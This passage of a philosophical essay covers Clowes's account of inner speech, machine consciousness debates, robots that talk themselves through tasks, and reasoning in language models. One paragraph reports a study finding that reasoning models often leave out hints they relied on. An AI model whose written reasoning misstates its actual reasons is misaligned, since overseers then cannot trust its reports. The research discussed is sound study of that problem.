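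Langland-Hassan's objection concerns what inner speech represents. Someone who silently says "The bank is closed" seems both to imagine the sound of the words and to think that the bank is closed. According to Langland-Hassan, the usual explanations of how inner speech helps metacognition need it to have both kinds of content, sound and meaning, but it is hard to explain how one mental state or process could have both. The imagined sound is about a sound, and someone who knew no English could imagine it too. The thought is about the bank, and it isn't clear why it needs a sound. If they are two separate states, the speaker may not learn anything about her thought from the imagined sound. He concludes that if inner speech is especially valuable for metacognition, nobody yet understands why.

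Clowes could reply that self-regulation does not require metacognition. A child who tells herself "stop" can respond to the word without forming any view about her own thoughts. Clowes and Morse's agents respond to their own commands although they have no thoughts to examine. This reconstructed reply preserves the link between inner speech and action, and probably the link to attention. Clowes would still need to answer Langland-Hassan to extend his account to experiences that involve awareness of one's own mind, such as catching oneself in a bad argument.

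### Inner speech as something people do

The philosophers Fernando Martínez-Manrique and Agustín Vicente offer some support for Clowes's account. They distinguish two explanations of why inner speech is useful. On what they call the format view, language gives thoughts a form in which they can become conscious. On their own activity view, inner speech is just speaking silently, and people use it for the same variety of purposes as ordinary speech, such as reminding, encouraging, warning and scolding themselves.

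This is close to Clowes's view that inner speech structures activity, and it avoids some of the objections above. The activity view allows for thoughts without words. It also helps explain Nedergaard and Lupyan's finding that talking aloud could make up for a lack of inner speech.

But the activity view only partly supports Clowes's account, because Martínez-Manrique and Vicente deny that inner speech has any one proper function, whereas Clowes gives self-regulation a special place. He could defend this with Vygotsky's account of development, in which other people's words regulate a child before the child's own words do. However, Daniel Gregory argues in *How not to decide whether inner speech is speech* (2022) that philosophers have accepted Vygotsky's account too uncritically. If it were wrong, adults might still use inner speech to direct their attention, but Clowes would have less reason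 to think that this is its main function, or that it explains how consciousness develops.

The activity view also suggests that inner speech affects experience much as other people's speech does. When a friend on a walk says "listen to that blackbird", the song stands out from the traffic, and saying "listen" to oneself may do the same. The practical advantages of inner speech are that it is available when nobody else is there and that the hearer chooses what to say.

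## Would a machine that talks to itself be conscious?

Clowes does not argue that it would. His fullest discussion of conscious machines is *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, a survey from 2005, the year of the simulations, which he wrote with Ron Chrisley and Steve Torrance to introduce a symposium. They apply to machine consciousness a distinction that the philosopher John Searle drew for artificial intelligence. Weak machine consciousness means modelling aspects of consciousness in an artificial system, much as a meteorologist models a storm without producing one. Strong machine consciousness means building a system that has experiences.

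Dualists reject the strong version because they hold that consciousness isn't physical, and some physicalists reject it because they define consciousness in such biological terms that no machine could have it. According to Chrisley and colleagues, many researchers avoid both arguments by taking an "engineering" approach. These researchers would be satisfied with a system that does things that require consciousness when a human does them. The survey lists 13 features such a system might have, including emotion, attention, planning and the ability to represent its own states. Inner speech is not on the list, although on Clowes's account it would help with several of these features.

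An easy criticism of this test is that a person has to be conscious to play chess, but nobody supposes that a computer playing chess experiences the game. The three philosophers accept that doubts might remain even about a machine with every feature on the list. They suggest that the fault may lie in our present concept of consciousness, which lets us imagine "zombies", beings that behave just like people but experience nothing. If people built machines with all these features and lived with them, they might come to see that a system with that design could not lack awareness.

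Doubts about machine consciousness could fade as we learn more. Many biologists once thought that living things needed a vital force, and the idea faded as they learned how cells work. But people might also start to call machines conscious merely because they have got used to chatting with them. The survey mentions researchers for whom even a simple chatbot could count as a case of machine consciousness if its users took it for one.

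Clowes's own interests are clearest in the section on development. It cites Vygotsky for the view that consciousness depends on social interaction, and describes a proposal that a robot could change from merely reacting to having intentions only through a long period of development. The three add that some people would refuse to call any system conscious if it could not develop, but they describe this view as controversial and do not endorse it. They were right to be careful, because if an exact copy of an adult appeared fully formed, most people would expect it to be conscious even though it had no childhood. Humans may acquire their kind of consciousness through development even if having it does not require development.

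In another passage, Chrisley and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Clowes while discussing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that scientists treat people's reports about their experience as data, without assuming that the reports are true. They think a robot's reports could serve as such data only if language were involved in what the robot was doing all along, and not just in labelling its surroundings or making plans. Here they apply Clowes's complaint about the language games to consciousness.

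Clowes took a clearer position three years later, when he and the Sussex neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Axioms, properties and criteria* (2008) that artificial consciousness is best pursued in its weak form, as a way of developing theories. Trying to build a conscious artefact presupposes a mature theory of consciousness, whereas a model can help researchers develop one, for example by turning a vague property into a mechanism they can test. Clowes had likewise written in *A self-regulation model of inner speech* that modelling could play "a central role" in understanding human consciousness.

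Clowes's theory of inner speech fits this modest programme. It offers a mechanism that engineers can build, the re-entrant loop, but it starts from people who already have experiences and explains how words help to organise them. If a machine had the loop but no experiences, its words would have none to organise, so the theory can't settle whether a machine that talks to itself is conscious. Clowes and Morse did not present their simulated agents as conscious, and Clowes denied that the agents had any high-level conceptual understanding.

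### Can the right processing produce experience?

Steels, whose agents checked their own sentences, preferred to leave open whether such a machine would be conscious. He thought a robot might reproduce the information processing behind an inner voice without any first-person experience, just as an actor can display anger so well that an audience can't tell the performance from the real thing.

Giving the robot a body and a developmental history would not settle whether it is conscious. The history would explain why the robot has a self-talk loop and why its words have the effects they do, but one could still ask whether any of this feels like anything to the robot. One could ask the same about a human brain, but each of us can start from our own experience, and other people are built much as we are.

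Torrance thinks the question rests on a mistake. *Thin Phenomenality and Machine Consciousness*, his contribution to the 2005 symposium, compares the usual idea of experience to the shine on a patent leather shoe, which seems to sit on top of the leather and the polish. He argues that critics of machine consciousness rely on this "thin" conception when they imagine all the processing going on without the experience, and that defenders rely on it too when they explain experience away or put it aside for later.

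On his "thick" conception, experience is part of living as an embodied creature with its own purposes and point of view. He draws on the theory of autopoiesis, which describes a living thing as a system that continually rebuilds itself and maintains a boundary with its environment. Even a single cell has something at stake, because it can fail to keep itself going. If experience is part of living this way, nobody can coherently remove it and leave everything else in place.

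Clowes's approach partly meets this objection, since it also treats the mind as growing out of bodily activity and dealings with other people. His simulation hardly meets it, because the agents' only "body" was a window moving over a flat picture, and when an agent dropped a shape in the wrong place, the lost points mattered only for the experimenters' selection procedure. A robot that had to find its own electricity would have a little more at stake, but it would still not produce and repair itself as an organism does.

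Torrance concludes that strong machine consciousness is further off than its supporters think, though he does not rule it out. A critic could say that he assumes the answer by defining experience as something that living bodies have. Torrance admits that he has no conclusive argument against people who find zombies conceivable, but he expects their arguments to lose their appeal as the thick conception is developed.

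### Robots that talk themselves through a task

The robot at Palermo that looked for an orange is part of a more ambitious project. *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (2020) distinguishes experiencing one's surroundings from self-awareness, which means turning attention to oneself, and aims to build a form of self-awareness in robots. It outlines a design in which the robot hears its own phrase and holds it in short-term memory while long-term memory supplies related facts, and these lead to another phrase or an action. The paper also proposes ways to test robots for self-awareness.

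In *What Robots Want?* (2021), Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella of the Palermo team had a humanoid robot called Pepper lay a table with a human partner, following rules of etiquette. When the partner asked Pepper to put a napkin in the wrong place, it talked through the conflict aloud, asked whether the partner really meant it, and then complied. Pepper completed more tasks with self-talk than without. Its self-talk is closer to self-regulation than anything Clowes and Morse's agents did, because it had to deal with a command that conflicted with a rule. However, its designers supplied the rules and the means of reasoning about them, and its remark that the situation upset it is not evidence that it was upset.

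Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues built a neater example of a robot learning something about itself from its own voice, described in *Real Robots That Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015). They used a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi in which three robots receive "pills", in effect taps on the head, and two of the pills make a robot unable to speak. The robots are asked which pill they received, and at first they have no way to tell. One says aloud that it doesn't know, hears itself say so, and works out that it can't have had the silencing pill. A person who did this would certainly be self-aware. The robot did it with a theorem-proving program, which is a good reason not to rely on the engineering test.

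In *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), nine researchers, including Clowes, reviewed a book on artificial consciousness chapter by chapter. One of them complained that the "conscious perception loop" in Chella's earlier robot, a museum guide, looked like an ordinary perception loop. The reviews are unsigned, so the complaint may not be Clowes's. The same complaint applies less strongly to "inner speech" in robots. That name is reasonable if a robot's words change what it does next, which researchers can test by removing the words, but this effect alone doesn't justify calling the robot self-aware.

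Self-talk also changes how people see a robot. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) compared people who met a Pepper robot that talked to itself with people who met one that talked only to them. The self-talk influenced how alive and intelligent the robot seemed. If our concept of consciousness does change as we live with machines, effects like this may be part of the reason.

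### Language models that write before they answer

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. "Reasoning models" are trained to write out their working before they answer. The resulting loop closely resembles Clowes and Morse's. The model's own words arrive through the same input as the user's, so whatever it has learned about responding to other people's language can also apply to its own.

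Clowes has not made this comparison in his published work on language models. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions about Andy Clark's philosophy using passages from 58 of his publications. They asked whether this outside store could be part of the system's cognition, as a forgetful man's notebook might be part of his. They concluded that it could not, because a separate app initiated the searches and the language model passively received the results. According to a footnote, this is the lead author's view, and not all three agree about it. The paper does not discuss inner speech, written reasoning or machine consciousness. Ciência Vitae lists a talk Clowes gave in April 2023 whose title mentions self-regulation and generative AI, but does not record what he said.

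The rest of this section therefore applies his ideas to systems he has not assessed in these terms. His work suggests four things to look for: a public language that the system adopts from others, self-cueing that regulates its activity, a history of development, and a body that acts in a world.

Language models plainly meet the first. They learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for one another.

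Experiments can partly settle the second. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and checked whether the answer changed. On some tasks the model relied heavily on the text, and on others it mostly ignored it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, waited until a model was about to stop reasoning and added the word "Wait". The model often went back over its work and corrected a mistake. Its score on 30 competition problems rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems, but the change in its behavior matters more here. Clowes and Morse's simulation lacked this kind of test.

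As with the simulation, there is a deflationary explanation, which is that writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that specially trained models could solve some artificial problems by producing rows of dots instead of reasoning. But Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when they replaced an ordinary model's reasoning with meaningless filler. What the words say therefore seems to account for part of the benefit, at least on tasks where changing them changes the answer.

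Written reasoning can also steer an answer without fully accounting for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) included hints about the answers in their questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. This makes a model's text an unreliable guide to its reasons. It is less of a problem for the comparison with inner speech as Clowes understands it, because a word such as "stop" can regulate an activity without describing what caused it.

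Whether language models have a history of development is disputable, but training, unlike simulated evolution, changes a single system over time. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without showing it examples of how to reason. The model began to write longer reasoning and recheck its steps, and its score on the same kind of competition problems rose from about 16% to 71%. It came to use self-directed words because they helped, which is what Clowes and Morse wanted to see.

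Vygotsky would still find a good deal missing. No adult guided this model through tasks before it learned to guide itself through them. It did learn from text full of people instructing, correcting and questioning each other, so one could say it took over the results of other people's development. But it read those exchanges without taking part in them, and Vygotsky thought taking part was essential.

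The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Many language models now run searches and operate software, and some control robots, so they can act on a world, but they do not have a body whose survival depends on what they do. How much this matters depends on what the body is meant to explain. Bryson, in *Embodiment versus memetics*, points out that experiments in which robots learn words through their bodies do not show that a body is necessary for human-like language, and give little idea of how a system might represent a word such as "infinity". Her argument concerns meaning, so Torrance could accept it and still deny that a system with nothing at stake has experiences.

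A system that met all four conditions would regulate itself with words much as people do, but most current theories of consciousness use other criteria. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) drew 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. These include a workspace that makes information available throughout a system, a model of the system's own attention, agency and embodiment, but not inner speech. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, though they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators.
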